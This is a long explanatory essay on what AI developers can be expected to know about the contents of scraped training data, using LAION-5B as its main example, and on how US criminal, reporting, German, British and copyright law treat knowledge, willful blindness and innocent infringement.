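# What AI developers should be expected to know about the contents of scraped training data

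## How scraped training sets are made, and what it means to know their contents

AI systems that generate text or pictures learn from very large collections of examples, mostly from the public web. One program follows links from page to page and copies what it finds, and other programs sort and filter the copies. The resulting web-scale corpus contains millions to billions of items, too many for people to read in full. Some are things nobody should have collected, such as sexual images of children, private photographs or pirated books. A company that trained a model on such items can often truthfully say that no one there had ever seen them. Whether that excuses the company depends on what counts as knowing and how much checking anyone can fairly demand.

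LAION-5B has an unusually full public record. It is a list of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption, which the non-profit LAION published in March 2022. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded LAION in 2021 to make open datasets and models. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the list. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that the list contained about a thousand links to suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries.

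### One photograph, from web page to model

Suppose a family blog has a photograph of a child's birthday party. The image tag in the page's code contains the file's address and alt-text, a short description for readers who cannot see the picture. Here the alt-text is "Anna's sixth birthday".

Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has archived the web since 2008, visits the page. Its recent snapshots each hold about 300 tebibytes of data from some 3 billion pages, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper that describes the dataset. Common Crawl stores its archive as WARC files with the raw crawl, WET files with plain text only, and WAT files with metadata and links (*Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024). LAION worked from the WAT files, so at this stage it had the picture's address and caption but not the picture itself.

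LAION's software then fetched the pictures, using about 300 cheap rented machines that worked through the links in batches of 10,000, each taking ten to fifteen minutes. The software threw out images under 5 kilobytes and captions under five characters, and passed the rest to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into strings of numbers called embeddings. The closer the two embeddings, the better the caption fits the picture. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 for similarity and other pairs below 0.26, which cut some 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. This filter measures only how well the caption fits the picture, so an illegal image with an accurate caption passes it easily.

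Anna's photograph is kept and becomes one row in a table, with its link, caption, height, width, CLIP score, and two numbers between 0 and 1 that estimate whether the image has a watermark and whether it is sexual or otherwise unsafe (the unsafe score). Beaumont (2022), announcing the release in *LAION-5B*, counted an image as unsafe if its unsafe score was above 0.5. About 3% of the collection, or some 180 million images, scored above that. LAION tried to remove illegal images but left offensive ones in, with their scores, so that users could decide what to do with them. The compilers of DataComp, a similar collection, instead discarded images and text that their classifiers flagged, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024).

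A model developer has to download the pictures. LAION supplied a free tool for this, img2dataset, and Beaumont reported that ten machines could fetch the whole collection in a week. The developer usually filters the images again. Early Stable Diffusion was trained partly on LAION-Aesthetics, about 1.2 billion English-captioned images that another LAION model had rated 4.5 or higher for beauty. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little in response to each image, and afterwards the model runs without the image files.

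*Models all the way down* (Buschek and Thorp, 2024) describes LAION-5B as an attempt to build a training set with "no humans in the mix". That is slightly too strong, since people at LAION looked at test results to set the CLIP thresholds, although nobody looked at Anna.

### Links that die and links that change

When the Stanford findings came out, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets offer links to the public web "with no images". That is correct about what LAION distributed, but LAION must have held the images at some point, because its software could not have scored them otherwise. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, mentions a 10-terabyte copy of the earlier and smaller LAION-400M that included the images. LAION kept this copy for internal use and, for licensing reasons, told everyone else to download the images themselves.

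Distributing links also means the compiler and the developer may never see the same file. If the family takes the blog down, the link to Anna's photograph no longer works. If the domain lapses and a new owner posts a different picture at the same address, the old caption is paired with the wrong image. Two developers who download a year apart get different collections, and neither exactly matches what LAION indexed. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on machine learning at scale, concludes for this reason that LAION is not a stable benchmark, and that researchers who treat their own copies as ground truth are probably using different subsets.

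A partial remedy is to check each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. LAION computed hashes for the LAION-5B images in early 2023, so anyone downloading them later can reject files that no longer match. The hashes came too late for the first Stable Diffusion, which the LAION paper had already described in October 2022. A strict check also rejects harmless pictures that a website has re-encoded, because re-encoding changes the hash.

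So an audit of the list, or of one copy, is good but imperfect evidence of what a particular developer held. A link may have worked in 2022 and been dead in 2023, or the reverse.

### Who could have looked

Crawl operators handle more pages than anyone else involved in making a training set, but they know the least about how those pages will be used. Common Crawl can show from its archive that a page existed and what it linked to, though it truncates long files (at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and at 5 mebibytes since).

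The dataset compiler, LAION in this case, is the first party to bring picture, caption and scores together. Only the compiler can fix the problem for everyone downstream, by removing a row before publication. A host such as the-eye.eu, the archive site that carried a copy of LAION-5B, may store only the table of text and numbers. It would then have to fetch each link to see the picture.

The model developer has the files on its disks and can run any check it likes on them before training, at its own pace. It is probably the party that matters most to the question of what was knowable. Stability AI also directly supported LAION's work. Beaumont thanks it and the AI company Hugging Face for the computing resources used to produce the dataset.

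The fine-tuner comes last, taking a finished model and training it further for a narrower purpose. A fine-tuner receives the model and perhaps a description of its training data. For early Stable Diffusion, that description led to a public list that anyone could inspect. Taylor and colleagues note that the 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large offers only a vague phrase about synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Nobody can use that phrase to find the training data and search it.

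### Four classes of material

What a check can find depends on what makes an item bad.

Some material is *illegal to hold*. CSAM is the clearest case, because the file itself is wrongful regardless of who has it or why. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of files they have identified, so software can recognise a known image without anyone opening it.

*Private* material is harder to identify, because the picture of Anna looks like any other birthday picture. It is private because of who she is and what her parents expected when they posted it. In 2024 Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that it believed exposed personal details of children. LAION confirmed private information at only some of them, but it removed every link that matched the group's list from Re-LAION-5B, its cleaned version of the dataset (LAION, 2024).

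Whether a file is *infringing* depends on facts outside the file, since a licensed copy of a photograph and a pirated one can be identical to the last byte. The LAION-400M table had a licence column, which LAION filled in where it found a Creative Commons licence in the image data and otherwise marked with a question mark. LAION-5B came with watermark scores, and 6.1% of the images in its English part, roughly 140 million, scored above 0.8. A watermark like those used by stock-photo agencies is a fairly strong sign that somebody claims the picture. LAION built the watermark detector because watermarks spoil image generators, but developers can also learn about ownership from the scores.

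The remaining class is material that is *lawful but dangerous*, such as a published virology paper that would help someone make a pathogen spread more easily. Possessing the paper is legal. The worry is what a model trained on it might do, so a developer has to judge the subject matter and cannot rely on a list of forbidden files.

### From strict liability to actual knowledge

Lawyers call the knowledge or intent that a law requires "scienter." Laws vary widely in how much they require, and "the developer knew" can mean several things. The table lists the standards from least to most demanding.

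| Standard | What makes the developer liable | A developer who meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Doing the act, whatever the developer knew and however careful it was | Has the file on its disks |
| Negligence | It should have known of a substantial risk and did not | Never wonders what a crawl of the open web might pick up |
| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable person in its position would have known the fact, so the law treats the developer as knowing it | Misses a widely reported finding about the very dataset it uses |
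| Recklessness | It knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead | Reads the compiler's warning and trains without any check |
| Willful blindness | It believes the fact highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it | Cancels a scan because of what the scan would show |
| Actual knowledge | It knows the fact | Has a list of the matching files |

Negligence and constructive knowledge overlap, but a finding of negligence faults the developer for careless conduct, while constructive knowledge treats the developer as having known a fact, so that a law that requires knowledge can still apply. Recklessness depends partly on whether the risk was unjustified, and a risk that an easy check would have removed is harder to justify than one nobody could have reduced.

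Most of the argument over training data ends up being about willful blindness, and the standard American formulation of that concept comes from a case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB. The fryer was made for a foreign market, so it had no US patent markings. Pentalpha copied everything but the cosmetic features, then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any US patent, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no problem, and Pentalpha began selling to an American retailer.

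In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. They set two requirements:

1. The defendant personally believed it highly probable that a fact existed.
2. The defendant took "deliberate actions" to keep from finding out.

The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The justices rejected that standard because a known risk falls short of a high probability and indifference involves no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost because it had withheld information from its lawyer, and the majority could think of no reason for doing so except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Court had accepted willful blindness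 in place of actual knowledge, and the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

Never running a scan is a less obvious example of a "deliberate action" than misleading a lawyer, and the opinion does not settle whether it counts. One of the lower-court rulings that the majority cited as broadly in agreement, from 2004, treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had facts pointing to likely crime and "intentionally failed to investigate". On that wording, a decision not to scan might be enough, provided somebody made that decision.

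Justice Kennedy dissented on the ground that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He added that blame may depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. That point applies to CSAM, where a developer has a strong reason not to open suspect files, since viewing them may itself be a crime. This is a much weaker reason for not checking at all, because LAION was able to match its dataset against hash lists in 2024 without opening any suspect links.

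### Knowing about the collection and knowing about the item

The first *Global-Tech* requirement refers to "a fact", which for a web-scale corpus could mean either that the collection contains some illegal images or that a particular file is one of them. General knowledge here means knowing the first fact, and item-level knowledge means knowing the second.

A developer can be practically certain that a scraped dataset contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without knowing where it is, as the 2024 clean-up of LAION-5B shows. LAION found 2,236 entries that matched lists of suspected CSAM, or about one in 2.6 million. The true count could be higher or lower, because lists of known files miss unreported material and many of the links were probably dead. At the measured rate, any given image is almost certainly not on the lists, but a random subset of 170 million images would contain about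 65 that are, and the chance that the full collection contained none would be practically zero.

Checking more images by hand barely helps. One person viewing an image a second, eight hours a day, would need about 800 working years to get through LAION-5B. Schuhmann reported a hand check of 3,456 samples from LAION-400M; a random sample of that size from LAION-5B would have had roughly one chance in 760 of including even one listed image. The same check found twelve sexual images, of which the automatic tagger had caught four. LAION concluded that the rate, under 1%, was too low to be an issue, but even a tiny percentage of a collection this size is a large number of images. Eight misses in 3,456 scale up to nearly a million untagged sexual images among 413 million, though the small sample makes this estimate rough.

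LAION had general knowledge, or something close to it. Schuhmann's August 2021 announcement said that LAION could not guarantee Common Crawl was free of illegal content, and it listed the filters LAION had built for that reason, including one that removed possibly sexual images whose captions mentioned children. Those filters suggest a state between general and item-level knowledge. A developer with the unsafe scores knows which files are suspect but doesn't know whether a given file is illegal until someone runs the right comparison.

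For each class of material, the evidence has to show what the developer already knew about the collection, whether a workable check could have identified the bad items, and what that check would have cost. If no such check existed, general knowledge may be all that anyone could have had. If one did, the developer's reasons for not running it matter, as does any record of what its staff said about it at the time.

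## What criminal law requires a holder of illegal images to know

An American prosecutor who wanted to charge a developer over the images in its training set would probably use section 2252 or 2252A of the federal criminal code, which overlap heavily. Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess "child pornography", the older legal term for CSAM. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if a child in the images is under 12 or has not reached puberty. Receiving or distributing carries 5 to 20 years. Downloading a picture counts as receiving it, so a developer who downloads images from LAION's links risks the heavier charge if it does so knowingly. Victims can also sue for damages.

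Congress gave honest holders only a narrow defence. It covers people charged with possession who had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each one or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them in the meantime. The limit of three comes from an earlier version of section 2252, which until 1998 required at least three items for a possession charge. Congress then lowered the threshold to one and added the defence for people with fewer than three. Section 2252 in the U.S. Code (2020) counts "matters" instead of images, so a lawyer could argue about whether a hard disk is one matter or millions, but prosecutors can instead use section 2252A, which counts images.

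This defence does not help anyone with a web-scale corpus. At the rate LAION measured in 2024, a random set of 8 million images, about 0.14% of LAION-5B, would be expected to include three illegal images, which is too many for the defence to apply. The defence also covers only possession, not receipt.

### Whether a list of links counts

The possession offence covers a "computer disk, or any other material that contains an image". A table of web addresses contains text, so someone who publishes one probably does not possess or distribute the images, even if some of the addresses lead to CSAM.

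Two other parts of section 2252A come closer. Since 2008 it has been a crime to knowingly access such material "with intent to view" it, but LAION's software fetched pictures to score them, and nobody intended to view them. It is also a crime to present or promote material in a way that "reflects the belief" that it contains CSAM. Someone who posted a list of links and advertised that they led to CSAM would fit that description. LAION did nearly the opposite when it filtered its list and told users that it had tried to remove illegal images.

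The stronger case against LAION would concern the pictures it held, on rented machines and in its internal copy of LAION-400M, while making its lists. Because those were image files rather than links, the only real question is what LAION knew. Distributing links also shifts most of the legal risk to the developers who run the download tool, because they receive the pictures directly from the websites.

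### Booksellers and couriers

Eleazer Smith, a 72-year-old Los Angeles bookseller, got 30 days in jail for selling *Sweeter Than Life*, a pulp novel he had never read, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry on *Smith v. California*. A city ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, whether or not the owner knew what was in it. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *Smith v. California* (1959), mainly because sellers who faced jail for any obscene book on their shelves would stock only what they had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. Justice Brennan, quoting a New Zealand case, called it unreasonable to demand "so near an approach to omniscience". He noted that legislatures can hold food sellers strictly liable for bad food, but the Constitution does not protect the sale of food as it protects speech.

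Model developers would like to be treated like the bookseller in *Smith*. The comparison is fair for images that no one has yet identified. It is weaker for known images, because software can compare every file in a corpus with a list of them, and Smith had no such way to check his novels. Brennan also left open whether a state could require a bookseller to investigate further, or to explain why he had not, which is more or less the question that scraped datasets raise.

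In *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc* (1994), the Supreme Court decided what the word "knowingly" applies to in section 2252, the CSAM statute. Rubin Gottesman had sold an undercover officer 49 pornographic tapes that Traci Lords made before she turned 18. Read grammatically, the statute required only that he knowingly ship the tapes. Seven justices rejected that reading and held that a defendant must also know that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. Otherwise, Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote, the law would cover a druggist who returns a customer's developed film without inspecting it, or a courier who delivers a box marked "film". The ruling was of little help to Gottesman, since the evidence suggested he had known Lords's age all along.

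In a footnote, the Supreme Court treated producers of pornography more strictly. They meet the performers and can check their ages, so it "makes sense to impose the risk of error on producers." The same reasoning would put the risk for a scraped dataset on whoever has the files and can check them. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have gone further and made dealers who knowingly trade in hard-core pornography bear the risk that a performer is underage. Most developers are not in that trade, but one that deliberately trained on the images with LAION's highest unsafe scores would resemble Scalia's dealer more than the courier.

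### The car from Tijuana

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a man's conviction for knowingly possessing marijuana even though he may not have known he had it. A stranger in Tijuana had offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the US border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he didn't know about the marijuana, and on one version of the evidence, he knew about the compartment but deliberately avoided finding out what was in it. Nine of the thirteen judges voted to uphold the conviction. They reasoned that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of, and that someone who deliberately stays ignorant is as guilty as someone who finds out.

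Anthony Kennedy dissented, and he objected to willful blindness again 35 years later in *Global-Tech*. He complained that the trial judge had not told the jury that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability of drugs. Kennedy wrote that a child who brings home a gift-wrapped package from Mexico and decides not to peek is still innocent.

Kennedy's point has since become part of the Ninth Circuit's standard jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, last updated in August 2026. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the illegal images were there and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They cannot convict someone who actually believed there were none, or who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". A developer who sincerely thought that LAION's filters had caught everything therefore could not be convicted on this charge, even if that belief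 was unreasonable.

According to the notes to the instruction, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence later. A judge may, however, tell jurors that a failure to investigate because of safety concerns does not count as deliberate. A developer who left suspect files unopened because opening them might itself be a crime could ask for a similar instruction, but the judge could refuse.

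### Knowing that some are in there

A developer might be sure that its corpus contains CSAM but have no idea where. The argument that this is enough for a conviction starts from the wording of the possession offence, which covers a disk "that contains an image". A developer who knows that at least one such image is somewhere on its disks knowingly possesses a disk that contains one, and the wording doesn't require it to know which file. Similarly, all thirteen judges in *Jewell* agreed that a smuggler who knows he has a controlled substance need not know which one. A man who learns that one of the thousand sealed envelopes in his safe holds an abuse photograph, and keeps them all, could hardly defend himself by saying he doesn't know which envelope it is.

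If being practically certain that a collection contains some CSAM were enough for guilt, the operators of every large file host and web archive would be criminals. Congress required such companies to report the CSAM they find but not to search for it, which would be strange if operating at that scale already made them guilty of possession. The defence for people with fewer than three images also counts against this reading, since nobody can destroy "each such image" without knowing which ones they are.

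Guilt would also depend on the size of the dataset. At LAION's measured rate, a random set of 100,000 images has about a 4% chance of including a listed one. The chance passes 50% at around 1.8 million images and 90% at around 6 million. A graduate student who knew that rate and downloaded 6 million random images would be aware of a high probability of having a listed one, while a classmate who downloaded 100,000 would not, though neither had seen anything suspicious.

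Courts have been wary of relying on general knowledge in other kinds of cases. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for criminal lawyers, describes how the Justice Department indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Officials had warned the company several times, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs. A dropped case sets no precedent, and UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but the FedEx case shows that a general warning can fall far short of knowledge about particular packages.

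A developer has less excuse than FedEx, because it chose the collection, keeps its own copy and can run any software it likes on the files. The man with the envelopes loses our sympathy mostly because he, too, could look inside. Even so, the argument against general knowledge is probably the better guide to how a court would treat a developer that never thought about scanning. That argument is much weaker for a developer that had a workable check, understood why it was needed and decided against it.

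### Who has to report

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a "provider" to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge" of it. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first failure, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. Before May 2024, the maximum was $150,000. The section does not require a provider to monitor its users or to "search, screen, or scan for" evidence of abuse, a phrase Congress adopted in 2018.

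Many of those who handle training data may not be providers. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a provider is either an electronic communication service, which roughly means a service that lets people send messages, or a remote computing service. The Code elsewhere defines a remote computing service as one that offers the public computer storage or processing.

- *LAION* gives the public a table and does not store their files, so it is probably not a provider.
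- *Hugging Face* hosts datasets and models that other people upload, so it probably is.
- *A model developer* training privately is probably not a provider. If it also runs a public image generator, it processes users' requests on its own computers and may well become one.

The reporting duty covers "any facts or circumstances" of an apparent offence, so a company that is a provider because of its image generator may also have to report what it finds in its training set. The compiler probably has no such duty. If it falls outside the definition of a provider, it also doesn't get the limited protection from liability that another section of the same chapter, the U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), gives only to providers and domain name registrars.

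### One copy at three dates

Take an American developer that downloaded every LAION-5B image it could reach in mid-2022 and still has them all.

In mid-2022, a thoughtful engineer who had read LAION's 2021 warning about Common Crawl would conclude that some CSAM had probably got through, but nobody had published a count. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company believed this was highly probable and avoided confirming it. The charge fails if the subject never came up, but it is plausible if an engineer proposed a scan and a manager refused for fear of the result. A refusal before the download might even support a charge of knowingly receiving the images, which carries a five-year minimum sentence.

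By January 2024, news outlets have reported about a thousand suspect links, and the company can no longer reasonably believe that its copy is clean. Because links die over time, a copy from 2022 probably has images that the later audit could not reach. The original download remains innocent if nobody knew or suspected enough at the time, but the company continues to possess the images for as long as it keeps the files. It can delete the whole copy, or find and remove the illegal images. Carrying on as before is the riskiest course, because the company would be doing so knowing what the copy probably contains. There is no fixed deadline, and the company could easily defend taking a few weeks to work out what to do.

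In December 2026, the developer can find the rows LAION removed by comparing the old table with the cleaned list LAION published in 2024. The comparison uses only text, so the developer doesn't have to open any images. A removed row doesn't prove that the file is illegal, because LAION removed other material too, but the comparison narrows the suspect files from billions to a few thousand. The problem is also well known enough that a federal appeals judge mentioned it in an August 2026 opinion. A developer who still has the old copy and has never made the comparison has few innocent explanations left, though having forgotten about the copy would still be a valid one.

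### Why a lawyer might advise against looking

Before a scan, a developer can say that it did not know which files were illegal. Afterwards it has a list of them, and keeping them is knowing possession. If it is a provider, it must also report them. If there are three or more images, deleting them the same day is no defence under section 2252A. The section's other defences are that the people shown were adults or that no actual minor was involved. Congress provided none for auditing or cleaning a dataset. A researcher who opens a flagged file to confirm what it is has accessed it with intent to view, and having a good reason to view it is not a defence.

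The doctrine of willful blindness is meant to stop defendants from benefiting from not looking, and it works against a company whose staff discussed the problem and decided to leave it alone. In the case against Backpage, a classified-ads site known for prostitution ads, prosecutors alleged such a decision, saying that managers had capped the number of child-exploitation alerts sent to the national center, according to Just Security. But a company where nobody raises the subject has no such decision on record. Carelessness is a complete defence to a crime that requires knowledge, so the law treats a company that worried about its data but did too little more harshly than one that never considered it.

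It is harder to say how much this deters people in practice. Prosecutors choose their cases, and they would gain little from charging a company that had scanned its data, reported what it found and deleted it. Still, a lawyer advising on a possible 20-year sentence will not want to rely on a prosecutor's discretion. An exemption for good-faith checking would be a simple fix, and the PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill in Congress, would offer some protection to developers who screen their data.

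### Germany and Britain

LAION is a German organisation, so German law matters to it at least as much as American law. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars led the legal analysis in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026). The study starts from a hypothetical case in which a user generates CSAM with someone else's model, then varies details such as the model's purpose and whether the provider moderates content to see who would be liable.

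The user is normally the main offender, but the person responsible for the model can be liable for supporting the crime. Under German criminal law, the defendant must be a human being, which would mean an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, but usually not an ordinary employee. American prosecutors, by contrast, can indict a company, as they did FedEx.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues discuss generated images, not training data, but the German rules on intent they describe apply generally. Negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one. Intent includes conditional intent, which roughly means seeing a result as possible and accepting it. If a German court applied this rule to a scraped dataset, general knowledge of its contents might create more legal risk than in the United States. A compiler who thought, "there is probably some in there,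 and we will publish anyway," would come close to meeting the definition, even without having avoided learning any particular fact.

Britain has dealt more directly with the fear of checking, though for tests of what models generate. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Without such a defence, a tester who succeeded in producing an image would commit an offence. A defence for that testing does not automatically cover searching a training set for photographs of real children.

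### Pictures of children who do not exist

So far it has been fairly clear which images are illegal, even when it was unclear who knew about them, but AI-made images make legality less clear too. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used Stable Diffusion at home to make obscene images of children and sent some to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing them but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The Supreme Court had protected the possession of obscene material at home in 1969, and in 2002 had refused to treat images made without real children as CSAM. The judges said they had misgivings about applying those cases to today's technology but were bound by them.

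The ruling gives developers little direct help, because a data centre is not a home. Other courts have also given less protection outside the home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, which concerned obscene anime images, the Eighth Circuit held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional. A crawl made today picks up synthetic images along with photographs, and a person may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar picture is synthetic. Under section 2252A, a defendant can escape conviction by showing that no actual minor was involved, unless the picture is an altered image of an identifiable child. A developer may now know that a file looks like CSAM without knowing that it is CSAM. Hash lists avoid this problem for images that investigators have already identified.

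Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, argues that a generated image can lose constitutional protection if the model was trained on real abuse images. That could matter for images from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION data. In Anderegg's case, the government conceded that no actual child could be linked to the images, and the court had too little evidence to examine the training data. But Judge Lee, in a concurrence to his own majority opinion, noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset, and suggested that demand for AI-made images might increase demand for real ones to train on. If a later court accepts Pfefferkorn's argument, an image's legality could depend on files that a developer downloaded years earlier and never checked.

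## How copyright law treats innocent, careless and willful copying

A developer that never considered what was in its training set has a complete defence to a charge of knowingly possessing CSAM, but not to a copyright claim from a photographer whose pictures it copied. Under American law, anyone who makes an unlicensed copy infringes directly and is strictly liable, according to *Innocent Infringer Defense*, a guide from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The developer may win on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, but fair use depends mostly on what the copier did with the work and how that affects the market for it. The developer's state of mind mainly affects how much it has to pay if it loses.

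It is also easier for a developer to know that scraped data contains copyrighted work than to know that it contains CSAM. CSAM is rare enough that a developer needs a check to find it, whereas copyright arises automatically when someone takes a photograph and lasts for decades. A developer that assumes any recent photograph on the web is under copyright will nearly always be right, but it usually doesn't know who owns the photograph or whether a licence covers it.

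### What each state of mind costs

An American copyright owner can ask for statutory damages, a sum per work that the court picks from a fixed range, instead of proving what the copying cost. Section 504(c) of the U.S. Code (2024) has three levels. This is what they come to for a developer that copied 1,000 registered works:

| The court finds | Damages per work | Damages for 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
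| Innocent infringement | As little as $200 | As little as $200,000 |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $750,000 to $30 million |
| Willful infringement | Up to $150,000 | Up to $150 million |

According to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code, the owner has to prove willfulness and the infringer has to prove innocence. If neither does, the middle range of damages applies, as it should for a developer that was merely careless. Congress did not define "willful", but courts generally take it to cover reckless disregard of the owner's rights as well as actual knowledge. A developer that read a warning about pirated material and trained anyway could therefore pay damages at the top rate, even if it never identified a specific pirated file.

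An owner can usually claim statutory damages only for a work registered with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began. Anna's parents never registered their birthday photograph, so they would have to prove an actual loss, which is probably close to nothing. The system works much better for publishers, record companies and stock-photo agencies. Courts also award statutory damages per work rather than per copy, and they treat all the parts of a compilation as one work.

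When a developer copies millions of works, even the minimum damages for innocent infringement can be ruinous. In litigation with the photo agency Getty Images, Stability AI admitted that LAION's English-language list includes about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites. If each were a separate registered work and a developer copied them all, which is unrealistic, the minimum damages would be about $2.5 billion for an innocent infringer and $9.2 billion for an ordinary one. Cases settle for less than the theoretical maximum, but the sums can still be large. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* came to roughly $3,000 a book, well within the range for ordinary infringement.

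These levels give a lawyer some reason to advise a developer against inspecting its data, since a developer that finds an agency's name throughout and copies the pictures anyway risks five times the ordinary maximum. That advice is worse for copyright than for CSAM, because a developer that doesn't look still faces damages of at least $750 per work unless it can prove innocence, and LAION's table lists the web address of every image. A developer can search those addresses for the big agencies and drop the matching rows before downloading anything, so it never copies those images.

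### Who can claim innocence

*17.38 Copyright—Damages—Innocent Infringement*, the Ninth Circuit's instruction for jurors in the western United States, requires the defendant to prove that it was not aware its acts were infringing and that it "had no reason to believe" they were. The second requirement brings in constructive knowledge, so sincere ignorance isn't enough.

Congress meant the reduction for small accidents. The notes to section 504, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2007), describe it as protection in cases of "occasional or isolated innocent infringement", and mention broadcasters and newspaper publishers as especially exposed. That description fits a newspaper that unknowingly prints a photograph its freelancer had stolen, but not the copying of several billion pictures from strangers.

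A developer could instead say that it knew the pictures were under copyright but believed that training on them was fair use. That belief, if reasonable, is a credible defense against a charge of willfulness. It is a weak basis for claiming innocence, because the developer would have to show that it had no reason to think the training was infringement, even while copyright owners were suing its competitors over the same practice. American judges have disagreed about whether such training is fair use. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup. The ruling held that Ross's copying of material from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service to build its training data was not fair use. The judges noted that the case did not involve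 generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so developers of image generators can still argue fair use, but they can't plausibly claim that they had no warning that their training might be infringement.

A court gives no weight to a claim of innocence if a proper copyright notice appeared on the published copy "to which the infringer had access", in the words of The IT Law Wiki. This rule, in section 401(d) for ordinary copies and section 402(d) for sound recordings, applies even if the infringer didn't read the notice. A proper notice normally has the © symbol or the word "copyright", the year of publication and the owner's name.

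It is less clear what counts as "access", and scraping raises that question. In the nearest precedent, a teenager named Whitney Harper downloaded 37 songs through a file-sharing program and said she was an innocent infringer because the files had no copyright notices. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that she owed $750 a song rather than $200 because she had access to the CDs sold in shops, which did have notices. The Supreme Court declined to take her case, but Justice Alito dissented and thought there was a strong argument that the rule does not apply to downloaded files.

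Suppose a photographer puts a copyright notice at the foot of every page of her website. LAION's software records the picture's address and alt-text but not the notice, and a developer downloads the picture from that address. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, the developer's claim of innocence fails because the developer had access to the page, which was one click away. On Alito's, the only copy that matters is the image file, which has no notice. The owner's best argument is probably that a company should not be able to improve its legal position by using software that discards notices. A Getty watermark shows the names of the agency and the photographer, but it may not be a notice in the proper form because it lacks the symbol and year. It would still count heavily against a claim of innocence.

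Congress wrote a more generous rule for nonprofit schools, libraries and archives, and for people who work for them. If they reasonably believed that copying a work was fair use, the court must waive all statutory damages, even if the copy had a copyright notice. A university laboratory that trains a model would qualify fairly easily, and Common Crawl could argue that it is an archive. The rule doesn't cover a commercial developer that downloads the same files, even if it sincerely believes the copying is fair use.

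### Stripping out the owner's name

Software that discards notices can also break a different law. Section 1202(b) protects "copyright management information", which includes the title, the author's name and the copyright notice. An owner who sues under it has to prove knowledge twice:

1. The defendant removed the information intentionally, or distributed works knowing that someone had removed it without permission.
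2. The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement.

Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and courts have generally not required registration. That makes the claim attractive to news websites, many of which never register their articles.

Most accidental cases fail on the second requirement. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose software resized pictures for property listings and dropped the hidden data naming the photographer. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company because the photographers had to show that it knew, or had reason to know, that infringement was a likely result. Showing that the missing names might someday make infringement easier was not enough. Resizing images and extracting plain text from web pages are routine steps in preparing training data,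 so a developer whose tools lose such information as a side effect can raise a similar defence.

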